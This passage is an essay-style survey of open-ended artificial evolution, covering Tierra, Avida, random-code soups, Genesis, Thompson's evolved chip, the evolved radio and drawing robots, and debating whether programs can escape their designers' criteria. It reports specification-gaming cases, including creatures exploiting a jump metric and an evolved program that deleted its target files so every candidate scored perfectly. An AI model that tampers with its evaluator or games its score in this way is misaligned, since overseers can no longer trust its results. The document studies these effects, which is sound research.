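| 0 | 40 | 80 | Short |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | Neither |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | Long |

Tierra itself behaved in much the same way. Settings that favoured short programs produced many small parasites, while settings that favoured long ones usually led to programs of several hundred instructions, and in one run to programs of more than 23,000. Ray chose whether being short would help a program, though he did not specify how programs would exploit each other.

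### Packard's distinction and Avida

In his 1989 paper *Intrinsic Adaptation in a Simple Model for Evolution*, Norman Packard called adaptation extrinsic when a fitness function specified from outside guides it, and intrinsic when it results from how individuals interact with each other and their surroundings.

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) describes Bugs, a later version of Packard's model. The bugs live on a grid with 50 blocks of food, each three squares by three. A bug inherits a table that determines its move for each arrangement of food it can detect. Living and moving use up its food reserve. A bug dies when its reserve is empty and reproduces when the reserve passes a threshold.

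In this world, all the bugs on a block usually end up circling through the same squares. Two bugs can't share a square, so a cycle of nine squares has room for nine bugs, while a cycle of two has room for only two. Blocks with longer cycles therefore send out more offspring, and longer cycles spread. No rule in the program rewards a long cycle. The advantage comes from the size of the blocks and the limit of one bug per square.

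Avida is a mixed case. Adami and Brown, in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, took Tierra as their model but placed the programs on a two-dimensional grid and bred them to do simple calculations. A program that performs one of the chosen tasks gets more computing time, which it can use to copy itself. Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv, in *Evolvability of the Genotype-Phenotype Relation in Populations of Self-Replicating Digital Organisms*, give Avida's definition of fitness:

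f = m / γ

Here γ is the number of steps a program needs to copy itself. The merit m is the number of its instructions that it uses, multiplied by any bonuses for tasks. Suppose program P uses 50 instructions and copies itself in 500 steps, so f = 0.10. Program Q uses 60 instructions, some of them for a calculation, and needs 800 steps. Without a bonus, Q's fitness is 0.075 and P will spread. If the designer doubles the merit of programs that do the calculation, Q's fitness rises to 0.15 and Q will spread instead. Part of the selection is still intrinsic, because the programs compete for time and space by copying themselves, but the bonus adds a goal set by the designer.

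### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida start with a handwritten ancestor. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts instead with a soup of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a language where only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each epoch, or round, the computer joins random pairs of programs end to end, runs each pair as one program and then separates the halves. The instructions can overwrite any part of the pair, so a program can alter both itself and its partner. A program that copies itself over its partner becomes two programs, and about 17 doublings would fill the soup.

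The researchers detected such takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed, because many copies of one program take up little space in a compressed file.

| Language and start | Length of run | Runs in which copies took over |
|---|---|---|
| Main language, random code | 16,000 epochs | 40% of 1,000 |
| The same without mutation, with a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 epochs | About 50% |
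| Main language, random code | 128 epochs | 3 of 1,000 |
| Main language, with one handwritten self-copier added | 128 epochs | 22% |
| A version of the language Forth, random code | 1,000 epochs | Almost all |
| SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, random code | Billions of program runs | None |

Even a working self-copier often failed to spread. In half of its encounters it was the second program of the pair, and the first could overwrite it. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write in SUBLEQ takes 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance. But no self-copier appeared in a variant where 25 bytes are enough, so length may not be the only obstacle.

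Copies took over even without mutation, and rarely did so early in a run, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same team at Google. Their detector tested single programs, so it could find the first self-copier even if it never spread. The first self-copier appeared after about 5 million programs on average in the original soup, and after 29 million when programs were generated completely at random. But random generation took only 450,000 programs when half the bytes on average were instructions, and 94,000 when the instruction half also included the byte value 64, which helps a program find the start of its partner.

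Random search was therefore faster, provided that people used their knowledge of the language and the length of the programs to choose a good mix of bytes. When the researchers instead gave each byte a 1% chance of mutating each round, the best mix needed about 1 million programs, while a uniform mix needed 440 million, far more than the original soup.

Programs still had to interact for a self-copier to take over, because a self-copier spreads by overwriting other programs. Selection begins only when something copies itself, so it can explain how self-copiers change but not how the first one arose. In a soup of programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw several waves of self-copiers. The early ones copied themselves a few bytes at a time, and later ones that used the processor's block-copying instructions usually replaced them.

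### Measuring open-ended change

Without a score to plot, it is hard to tell whether a population is still adapting or merely changing at random. Bedau and colleagues give each genotype a counter, aᵢ, that records how many time steps it has existed. The idea is that useful innovations persist. From these counters they calculate:

A = the sum of aᵢ over all genotypes now present
mean activity = A / D

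D is the diversity, the number of genotypes present. If three genotypes are 90, 8 and 2 steps old, then D is 3, A is 100 and the mean activity is about 33.

A genotype can also last a long time by luck. The researchers therefore run a "neutral shadow", a second population with the same timing of births and deaths and the same mutation rate, but with parents chosen at random. If genotypes in the shadow rarely last beyond 10 steps, only the 90-step genotype in the example is evidence of adaptation.

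*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) uses these measures to sort evolving systems into three classes. Systems in the first class show no adaptive activity. In the other two, useful innovations keep appearing, but total activity stays within limits in the second class and grows without limit in the third.

Bugs and Evita, a Tierra-like world without parasites, adapted early in their runs and then drifted among variants that did equally well. Echo, in which agents fight, trade and mate, fell into the second class. The fossil record fell into the third, because the diversity and total activity of families of organisms have risen over roughly the last 500 million years. Bedau and colleagues admit that recent fossils are easier to find, which exaggerates the rise. They add that the fossil curve resembles the early part of a Bugs run, so life on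 Earth might still be in a long initial phase. They think it more likely that living things keep creating new niches for each other, which the models did not allow.

Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* reports the first artificial system to reach the third class. The system, Geb, is a grid of 20 × 20 squares on which agents with evolving neural networks can turn, move, mate and kill. Selection comes entirely from the agents' own mating and killing. After Geb passed the test, Channon looked for weaknesses in it, changed the way it uses the neutral shadow, and found that Geb passed the stricter version too. But Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, built toy models that also showed unbounded activity. He called their success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than unbounded activity. Any run is also finite, so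 "unbounded" can only mean that the curve had not levelled off when the run ended.

Measures of complexity have a different weakness, because they can give a high score to a soup with no variety. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues subtract the compressed size of the soup, in bits per byte, from the entropy of its individual bytes. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits and can't be compressed, so they score 0. If every program is the same sequence of 64 different bytes, the entropy is 6 bits and the compressed size is almost 0, so the soup scores nearly 6. This makes the measure good at detecting a takeover.

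Ray's longest runs lasted up to 2.86 billion steps, with settings that favoured neither short nor long programs. Programs of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Then, within one or two million steps, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over, and the communities never again settled outside this range. Two communities died out, probably because the longer programs picked up too many mutations with each copy. One run produced programs of 1,180 different lengths, but Taylor considers most innovations in such systems to be "more-of-the-same", such as more efficient code.

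### Genesis and the claim to have removed fitness

In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) presents a platform for studying evolution after "complete fitness removal" and says that no earlier work had examined this empirically. Each agent uses energy in proportion to the length of its genome raised to the power of 1.5, so an agent with a genome four times as long uses eight times as much. Agents must also stay within fixed resource limits. The program then picks survivors by dominance on energy efficiency, success at acquiring resources and stability of interactions. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

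Dominance needs no weights, but it does need a list of what to measure. Among the three images from the start, A is the most symmetrical, C is the most complex and B lies between them on both, so none dominates another. B would dominate a fourth image with a symmetry of 0.4 and a complexity of 0.6, and would beat it under any weights. Genesis likewise removes w but keeps the features, which Sharma chose. Being good at something else would not help an agent unless it also improved the agent's result on one of the three measures. The claim to have removed fitness therefore holds only if "fitness" means a single number.

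Genesis also has two mechanisms against stagnation. One adjusts the severity of the constraints to keep 70% to 90% of the population viable. The other keeps an archive of unusual genotypes, cuts back dominant lineages and reintroduces archived genotypes when novelty runs low. Evolutionary activity continued in seven of 12 runs of 10,000 generations, judged by whether the median share of genome changes that lasted more than 500 generations was at least 10%. When Sharma removed either mechanism, the failure rate rose from 42% to over 90%, so the activity depended heavily on rules designed to sustain it.

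The runs did significantly better than four baselines, including novelty search. But none of the four is a neutral shadow, so the comparison does not show how many changes would have lasted by chance. In every successful run, the complexity of the agents levelled off between 140 and 155 on a compression-based scale. The steep penalty on long genomes may be one reason, though Sharma suspects that fixed physical laws in general are the cause.

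Sharma then tested whether agents would overcome this limit if they could alter their environment. In ten runs, agents could release a lasting chemical but incurred a penalty for doing so. In ten control runs, they incurred the same penalty but released nothing. The chemical built up as intended, but the complexity of the agents' actions was 0.068 in both sets. The control is well designed because it separates the effect of the chemical from that of the penalty. However, the complexity of the agents themselves was 0 in both sets, which is hard to compare with the earlier 140 to 155. The experiment shows that this form of environmental change did not help these agents, but it provides little evidence about whether other forms could.

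The claim to be first is wrong. Ray's Tierra let programs evolve without a fitness function in 1991, and Bedau and colleagues compared such systems with neutral shadows in 1997. Tierra also has a better claim than Genesis to have removed the fitness function. Its reaper deletes programs based on age and errors, but no part of the system compares programs on a list of desirable qualities.

Sharma next plans to evolve the physical laws as well, with worlds reproducing in proportion to the complexity they sustain. That would bring back an explicit fitness function, but one that scores worlds instead of agents.

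### What stays fixed

In 1992 Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that nothing else in Tierra was predefined "except for the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in". That exception is large, because a program in a simulated world, unlike a physical device, can be affected only by what the simulation's code provides for.

| System | What is in short supply | What the programmer fixes |
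|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Computing time and memory | The 32 instructions, the slicer and reaper, mutation rates, the first program |
| Bugs | Food and space | The food blocks, the costs of living and moving, the senses and possible moves |
| Avida | Computing time and space | The instructions, the first program, the rewarded tasks and their bonuses |
| Random-code soup | Space in the soup | The instructions, the length of programs, the rule for pairing them |
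| Geb | Space on the grid | The five actions, the type of neuron, a limit of 20 neurons per agent |
| Genesis | Energy and other resources | The cost formula, the resource limits, the three measures, the archive |

The instruction set limits the programs' abilities and also fixes how their code produces behaviour. Taylor points out that in Tierra the operating system interprets the programs' code, so the relation between code and behaviour can't evolve. Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv tried to let this relation evolve in a system called Physis. Each genome begins with a description of a processor and its instruction set. The program first builds this processor and then runs the rest of its code on it, so mutations can change the meaning of the code as well as the code itself.

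The researchers ran populations of up to 20,000 programs, some without rewards and some with Avida-style bonuses for calculations. Without rewards, descendants of one ancestor cut their average copying time from 857 steps to 414. The definitions of instructions changed considerably, especially in the runs with bonuses, where programs had to evolve instructions for reading and writing numbers because the ancestor had none. But at least 90% of each population always kept the original processor structure, and the number of instructions stayed the same. Programs had to build every new instruction from a basic set that the researchers had written and that mutations could not change.

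## Unexpected effects of the physical environment

Unlike a program in a simulated world, a physical circuit responds to heat, stray electrical fields and the wiring of its power supply, even if its designer never considered them. When circuits evolve, selection can favour those that use any of these effects to raise their score. Three examples are an "ear" made of iron threads, a chip that tells two tones apart, and an oscillator experiment that produced a radio.

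### An ear made of iron threads

The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask wanted machines that could work out their own relation to their surroundings, without relying on sensors chosen by a designer. As Bird and Di Paolo explain in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, he put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current through it. Threads of iron formed where the most current flowed. A thread conducts better than the liquid, so it draws more current and tends to last, while a thread that carries no current dissolves. The total current was limited, so the threads competed for it.

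Pask and his collaborator Stafford Beer cut sections out of some threads and saw them grow back. One night in 1956 or 1957 they tried a harder test, to see whether the threads could come to respond to sound. They hung a microphone out of the window to pick up the traffic in Baker Street, measured the dish's electrical response, and rewarded it with more current, which allowed more growth. Beer recalled Pask saying "It's growing an ear" after studying the dish.

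In further experiments, Pask trained a thread network to respond to a 50 Hz tone and then to distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. This took about half a day, according to *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002). He also grew networks that detected magnetism and differences in acidity.

The experimenters set the criterion by deciding which responses earned extra current, and they chose sound as the stimulus. They did not design the structure that detected the sound, since the reward encouraged growth without specifying its form. The threads varied and competed, but the dish had no population or generations, so this was training rather than an evolutionary algorithm. Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish, so it is hard to judge how much the result depended on the person controlling the current.

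### A chip that tells two tones apart

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved circuits on a reconfigurable chip, which software can rewire by loading a new string of bits. The circuits used a corner of 10 × 10 cells, each designed to work as a logic gate. A genotype of 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and how it connected to its neighbours.

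The circuit had to output 5 volts for a 1 kHz tone and 0 volts for a 10 kHz tone, or the reverse. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock or external components, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, but the circuit had to measure periods about 100,000 times as long.

The program loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage during each burst. The fitness function was:

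fitness = (1/10) · |k₁ · (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|

The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, which corrects for the slight effect of the tone's frequency on the measurement. Without this correction, circuits that merely copied the input to the output earned a little fitness, and evolution got stuck on them. Earlier runs had also failed when Thompson scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, which gave no credit for small improvements.

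The best of the first 50 random circuits produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson wrote a program to find out which cells the final circuit needed. The program froze each cell in turn at a constant output and left it frozen if the score did not fall. The circuit needed 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

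In later tests, the circuit showed no activity while the input was high, but within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, its output reflected how long the pulse had lasted. Bird and Layzell suggest that the timing may depend on parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of small amounts of charge in parts of a chip.

A circuit that relies on such effects may fail when conditions change. Thompson heated and cooled the chip. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range that had occurred during evolution. At 43°C and 23.5°C, its output was wrong for a small fraction of the time on one of the tones. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the population performed almost perfectly in the new location, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

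*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) says that Thompson's circuit worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions. Thompson's measurements show that it depended less on temperature than that. He proposed to reduce the dependence by testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that selection would favour circuits that worked on all of them.

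### An oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, without the capacitors that normally set its timing. His hardware, the evolvable motherboard, connected ten transistors through a grid of about 1,500 programmable switches, and evolution decided which switches were on. The target frequency was 25 kHz. Bird and Layzell give the fitness function as:

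fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, otherwise

Here a is the average strength of the output and f its average frequency, based on 20 samples taken over 2 milliseconds. The lowest and highest frequencies among the samples are f_min and f_max, so the ratio f_min/f_max rewards a steady signal. The constant k makes the second term 3 for a steady signal at 25 kHz. A steady signal at 15 kHz gets 1.8, and one that averages 25 kHz but varies between 20 and 30 kHz gets 2.

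Layzell included the term a to address the bootstrap problem. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, and his preliminary runs, which rewarded only oscillation, had failed. The term a rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were apparently amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and the waves stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond test to earn a good score. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that this kind of receiver needs. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came close.

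An editing error in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, wrongly implied that the researchers had provided the aerial. The journal printed a correction, because the result is interesting precisely because they had not. But the radio also scored well without doing what Layzell wanted, which was to generate its own signal.

Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. In earlier experiments, some used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to earth and stopped working when someone unplugged it. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, which confirmed the explanation. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again, with the iron on or off, after the program reloaded them, but only if it set the switches in the original order.

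### New sensors and epistemic autonomy

The theorist Peter Cariani divides an adaptive device into sensors, effectors (such as wheels or grippers), and the coordination that links them, and he classifies devices by which of these parts can change.

| Class | What can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | Most production-line robots |
| Adaptive in its responses | What the device does when its sensors give a certain reading | A robot that learned to judge by size which objects were too heavy to lift |
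| Adaptive in its sensors | What the device can detect (a device in this class may also build new effectors) | Pask's ear |

Bird and colleagues use an alphabet to explain the difference between the last two classes. A device that adapts its responses can form new words from the letters it has, while one that adapts its sensors can add letters.

For example, suppose a robot with only a brightness sensor has to tell food from poison. If the two are equally bright, the robot gets the same reading from both and can't learn to tell them apart. If they differ in temperature and the robot grows a heat sensor, the task becomes easy.

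Cariani (1998) says that a device that can change its own sensors gains a degree of "epistemic autonomy" from its designer, meaning control over what kinds of information it receives. The designer no longer has to know in advance which features of the world the device must sense to do its task. Cariani's biological example is the immune system, which constantly produces new antibodies and makes more of those that recognise foreign substances well. He also describes easier ways of extending the senses, such as using a Geiger counter to turn radiation into audible clicks, or pushing an object to learn something that looking at it doesn't reveal.

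Pask wrote that his devices could alter their own "relevance criteria", a phrase Cariani uses for the features of the world that matter to a given task. The ear could come to treat vibration as relevant, but the reward still determined the task. Cariani uses a separate term, "evaluative criteria", for the standards for judging a device's performance. These standards drive the changes in its sensors and responses, and he argues that a device that can rebuild itself depends more on the goals implicit in them than on its own history.

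His later work keeps this separation. Cariani (2009), in *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines*, applies the idea of new sensors to the brain, where groups of neurons might act as internal sensors and produce new types of signal, or new concepts. *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors*, an abstract on the same themes, describes purposive systems as having embedded goals, adjusting their actions according to evaluative criteria, and having agency to the extent that they can pursue internal goals autonomously. But a system can pursue an internal goal without being able to change it. Ackley and Littman's agents, for example, kept the same evaluation network for life.

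Few researchers have continued the work on physical sensors. *Evolution in Materio* reports a version of Thompson's task that used a physical material instead of a reconfigurable chip, with tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. Fitness was the percentage of samples with the correct output. Some attempts failed, but others produced a working discriminator.

Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, writes that little has happened since Pask and Thompson, mainly because robots cannot easily change the physical structure of their sensors. He proposes adding a layer of very general sensors, such as ones that detect a wide range of radio frequencies, and software that searches for useful ways to interpret their signals. The robot's existing controller would stay the same. The added layer would let the robot use information its designer had not foreseen, but a person would still supply the sensors and the task. Braccini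 has not yet tested the idea in experiments.

### Same criterion, different winners

In all three devices, the physical environment changed what satisfied the criterion, but the criterion stayed the same. Extending the earlier notation, the score can be written as f(x, e; w), where e is the environment. The environment can affect the ranking of candidates even when w is fixed.

Suppose a camera measures the symmetry of printed copies of images A and B. With weights of 0.7 for symmetry and 0.3 for complexity, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.56. A shadow then falls across one half of A and lowers its measured symmetry from 0.9 to 0.5. A's score drops to 0.41 and B wins, although the weights have not changed.

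| Device | Criterion | What unexpectedly satisfied it | What a person had chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pask's ear | A response to sound that earns more current | A network of iron threads | The stimulus and the reward |
| Thompson's chip | A large difference in output between two tones | Effects between cells with no working connection | The tones and the formula |
| Evolved radio | A strong output with a steady frequency near 25 kHz | Radio waves from nearby computers | The target frequency and the formula |

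The radio is the clearest test. If someone had switched off the computers, its score would have dropped, but the target would still have been 25 kHz. Only Layzell could change the criterion, for example by setting the target to 50 kHz. Thompson did change his criterion when he corrected k₁ and k₂. He did so because of an unforeseen effect in the measuring equipment, but the decision was his own.

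The ear is a less clear case because a person controlled the reward. If Pask had begun to reward responses he had not planned to, the criterion would have changed in Pask rather than in the dish, much as a user's taste changes during interactive evolution.

### Robots that draw

The radio came about by accident, but Bird and colleagues at the University of Sussex deliberately allowed for unexpected results when they evolved their drawing robots. They used fitness functions near the implicit end of the scale, which specified as little as possible about the drawings.

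The first fitness function rewarded a simulated robot for raising or lowering its pen shortly after its sensor detected a line on the floor. An evolutionary algorithm set the strength of the connections between the robot's seven sensors and six motor neurons.

Moderately successful robots followed a wall to a corner, then drove back and forth over a mark while moving the pen up and down. The best ones drew a continuous line along the walls on their first lap and added a row of marks beside it on the second. The score had no term for walls, but robots could use them as a guide because they were always there. When the researchers also rewarded robots for marking the whole arena, the robots turned away from the walls and drew across the middle.

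The second function was "ecological". The researchers scattered small circles of "food" over part of the arena, and a robot scored a point whenever its line crossed a new circle. The robot used energy while its pen was down, and the trial ended after a minute or when the energy ran out. A robot's fitness was its lowest score over several trials, which favoured reliable strategies.

The patterns depended on the robot's neural network and on how the simulation modelled its motors:

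| Neurons | Motor model | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Simple | A fan of curves shaped like orange segments |
| 20 | Simple | Loops, and sometimes overlapping segments |
| 40 | With inertia and momentum | Circles of different sizes |
| 20 | With inertia and momentum | Spirals |

A real robot with one of the 40-neuron networks also drew orange segments, but it placed them closer together than the simulated robot did and tended to begin with a full circle. When the researchers put the food beside a wall and marked the place with a light, the robots drew less regular loops.

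The fitness function influenced these shapes without describing any of them. In the best fans, the gap between curves was slightly larger than a piece of food. A robot scored only once for each piece, so closer curves would have wasted energy. The researchers had indirectly set the spacing when they chose the size of the food.

### Invention and gaming

Lehman and colleagues received 90 submissions and selected 32 first-hand accounts of evolution surprising researchers. The collection shows how varied these surprises are, but not how often they happen, because the editors chose the best stories.

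In one experiment, Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first measured the highest point that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. To prevent this, he instead measured how far the block that had started out lowest rose above the ground. The scores of some creatures then increased almost tenfold. These creatures had a heavy "head" on a long pole, and they exploited the new measure by kicking off, falling head first and swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

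A different group disabled the gripper of a robot arm to see how many places the arm could still move a small box to. They expected it to push the box around. Instead, the search found movements that struck the box at the right angle to force the gripper's fingers open, and the fingers then closed around the box and held it. In another experiment, researchers evolved ways for a six-legged robot to walk and classified them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought walking with no foot ever touching the ground was impossible, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

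Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, but the creatures on poles scored well without jumping. The search worked in the same way for the elbow-walking robot, but that result is better described as an invention, because the experiment was meant to help damaged robots keep moving and a robot with six broken feet could walk on its elbows. The gripper result undermined the experiment its designers had planned, but it would be useful to someone whose robot had a broken gripper.

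Bird and Layzell argue that simulating the evolution of a new kind of sensor is practically impossible, because the programmer must specify in advance how each stimulus affects each sensor. Cariani goes further in his dissertation, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions* (1989), arguing that computers cannot generate any new primitives because their behaviour is completely specified.

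But a programmer can specify a simulation completely without knowing everything it allows. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated soft robots whose bodies shrank to a few cells. The simulator calculated the motion of such small robots in larger time steps, so their lowest cells could sink into the ground before it detected the collision. It then pushed them out with a strong upward force. This added energy, which the robots used to vibrate across the floor, though nobody had intended the force as a means of travel.

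Bird and Layzell are right in the sense that a simulated circuit could not have picked up a computer's radio waves unless someone had included radio waves in the simulation. However, a designer trying to predict the results can be as surprised by an overlooked consequence of the code as by a stray signal in the room.

### What a changing criterion would need

One accident from the same collection came close to changing the criterion itself. Researchers were evolving computer programs and scored each one by how closely its output matched a target stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With no target left, the scoring code gave a perfect score to that candidate and to the others in the population, so in effect any output met the criterion.

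This damaged the evaluator but did not make it evolve, because there was only one scoring program. No versions competed, and nothing copied the damaged version because of its effects. A criterion can evolve only if its scoring mechanism varies, passes on its variations, and leaves more or fewer copies depending on their effects.

Thompson's equipment could produce variation in the fitness function. His fitness formula ran outside the part of the chip that evolved, but one could put a scoring circuit in another corner of the chip and let mutations change its bits too. Some versions of this circuit might respond to the difference between the tones, others to the strength of the output or the temperature of the chip.

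Selecting among these scoring circuits is a harder problem. If each circuit spread by giving high scores to the candidates it travelled with, it would have the same flaw as images that carry their own weights. Testing the circuits against correctly labelled signals would prevent this, but a person would then be setting the higher-order criterion again.

Alternatively, physical consequences could determine which robots reproduce. For example, battery-powered robots could each inherit a scoring circuit and use it to learn which actions to repeat. Whenever a robot's battery reached a certain charge, a computer would copy the robot's genotype into a new robot. If the charging points happened to give off a magnetic field, a mutation that made the scoring circuit respond to magnetism could spread, because robots with that circuit would learn to approach the charging points. Nobody would have written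 "approach magnetic fields" into a fitness function. This would combine Pask's unplanned sensors with the inherited evaluation networks of Ackley and Littman's agents.

The designer would still decide what charges a battery and how much charge a robot needs before the computer copies it. But the robots' own standard of success could change in response to a property of the room that the designer had not considered. In the ear, the chip and the radio, such properties could affect only how a device met a standard that someone else had set.

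## Whether the programmer's criteria can ever be left behind

Many of the systems above use one criterion to revise another, and Johnson suspected that even a program like Colton's must ultimately rely on a measure that a person chose. There is a general argument that the same is true of every program that changes its own standards.

### The regress argument

1. A system that revises its criteria does so by some rule. Otherwise the changes are random.
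2. Either that rule came from outside the system, or the system produced it by following a further rule.
3. The same is true of the further rule, and of any rule behind it.
4. A program starts with a finite amount of code, so the chain must end at a rule that the program did not produce.
5. Every such system therefore depends on at least one rule that came from outside.

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, describes genetic algorithms as rules that change other rules "while remaining unchanged themselves". In the example of the three images, a further function could score different versions of M, perhaps by how well they predict a person's next choice, but someone would have to supply that function too. Each extra level makes the outside rule's effect on the pictures less direct but does not remove the rule.

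The argument works, but its conclusion is modest, because a rule that came from outside may no longer be in force. Some of the coding agents described earlier can edit their own editing code, so a program could begin with a rule for accepting edits and then accept an edit that replaces it. The original rule would explain how the new one arose but would no longer determine which edits the program accepts.

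An outside criterion can also come from the environment rather than the programmer. If the battery-powered robots imagined earlier came to seek out magnetic fields, that preference would depend on the wiring of the room. An outside rule can also leave most of the content open. Ray wrote the rules by which Tierra copied and deleted programs, but parasites evolved without any rule about them.

### Origin, foresight and control

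A criterion can be "beyond the programmer" because it came from somewhere else, because the programmer could not have foreseen it, or because the programmer no longer controls it. Suppose a programmer needs weights for symmetry and complexity:

| How the program gets its weights | Did she supply them? | Could she have foreseen them? | Can she still change them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She types in (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
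| She types them in and launches the program on a probe that accepts no commands | Yes | Yes | No |
| The program fits them to two recorded choices that she has read | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program fits them to choices that strangers will make next year | No | No | Yes |

The regress argument concerns only the first of these questions. In the last two rows, it shows only that somebody supplied the rule for fitting weights to choices, while the weights themselves came from other people.

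Programs have long behaved in ways their programmers did not foresee. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that learning machines might develop unforeseen strategies faster than their programmers could follow. McCormack, Bown and colleagues (2012), in *Ten Questions Concerning Generative Computer Art*, point out that all but the simplest programs can run in too many ways for anyone to predict them all, which is one reason software has bugs.

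Boden considers the evolved radio's aerial merely unforeseen, because the researchers could have thought of it, but she considers the influence of accidents such as the soldering iron unforeseeable.

McCormack and colleagues place computers on a scale from tool to assistant, collaborator and artist, with the machine's creative agency growing as the artist's control shrinks. The program on the probe doesn't fit this scale. Its programmer has lost all control over it, yet it applies her weights exactly as she entered them, so losing control of a program does not make the program's standards its own.

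### Boden on accident and selection

*Anonymity and Evolutionary Art* (Boden, 2011) examines the case of Paul Brown, an artist who wanted his own standards to disappear. He had used computers for about forty years, partly in the hope of losing his personal style, but people who knew his work could still recognise it. He then joined the team that evolved the drawing robots. Picking the drawings himself would probably have preserved his style, so the team needed an automatic fitness function.

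Boden allows that such a function may itself evolve, either automatically or through a person's choices, and that a physical accident may start a new style. In the 1970s, the moving legs of a sculpture by Darrell Viner scratched the floor of London's Royal Academy, and the pattern interested Viner so much that he went on to make art by simulating the process. But he had to notice the scratches and decide that they were worth pursuing. Boden argues that a new style in the robots' drawings would likewise last only if Brown, or a fitness function that had evolved under his direction, selected it. She therefore calls the fitness function the project's "Achilles' heel".

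Relying on Brown to decide what counts as fit has two weaknesses. The creativity behind the drawings may be his, even if he never foresaw them. He may also be unable to keep his taste out of the fitness function, because he cannot say what his personal style consists of, and people judge whether a drawing is coherent largely without knowing how they do it.

Brown could try to reward only features that almost everyone likes. Boden suggests two: shininess, which people may find attractive because their ancestors needed to find water, and fractals, which are patterns that look similar at different magnifications. She cites evidence that people looking at natural images prefer a fractal dimension (a measure of such a pattern's complexity) of about 1.3. Such a fitness function might hide Brown's individual style, but it would still reflect the judgement of "a generic human being".

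Her point about selection is largely right for any algorithm that uses a score, because a trait that lowers the score tends to die out wherever it came from. It also explains why novelty alone doesn't produce a style. Boden notes that Sims's program could nest one whole image formula inside another, so its pictures sometimes looked nothing like their parents, and users who tried to steer it towards certain shapes or colours soon lost them. Latham's later program allowed only small changes, which kept the results within his own recognisable style.

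But a trait can also last because it does not affect the score. If robots that turn left and robots that turn right score equally well, one lineage may keep turning left for many generations. Boden accepts this earlier in the same paper, when she says that robots could develop their own "quasi-signatures" from mutations that do not reduce their fitness. So a new feature can last even if neither the artist nor his fitness function favors it, as long as neither selects against it. A feature that is not selected for may also disappear by chance.

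### Jennings's creator among critics

Brown is a single judge, and Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, argues that a system with only one judge can't develop standards of its own. He calls the missing quality "creative autonomy" and gives three conditions for it:

- *Autonomous evaluation:* the system can judge a work without consulting anyone while it forms its opinion.
- *Autonomous change:* it starts and guides changes to its standards without explicit directions about when and how to make them.
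- *Non-randomness:* neither its judgements nor its changes of standard are purely random.

A trained preference model evaluates autonomously, because an autonomous system may collect opinions beforehand. The ban on randomness excludes a program that picks new weights at random, but a program may still test random variations. *A General Framework for Describing Creative Agents* (2016) supports the ban. It describes systems whose evaluation changes at random and points out that they cannot learn, because they ignore the works they have already judged.

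Autonomous change is a harder condition to meet. A system fails it if it waits for someone to approve its new standards, or if it derives them from someone else's taste by a fixed rule, such as always liking the opposite.

Jennings sketches a creator that might succeed. It keeps a record of standards in separate parts:

E = (E_typical, E₁, …, E_own, …, E_N)

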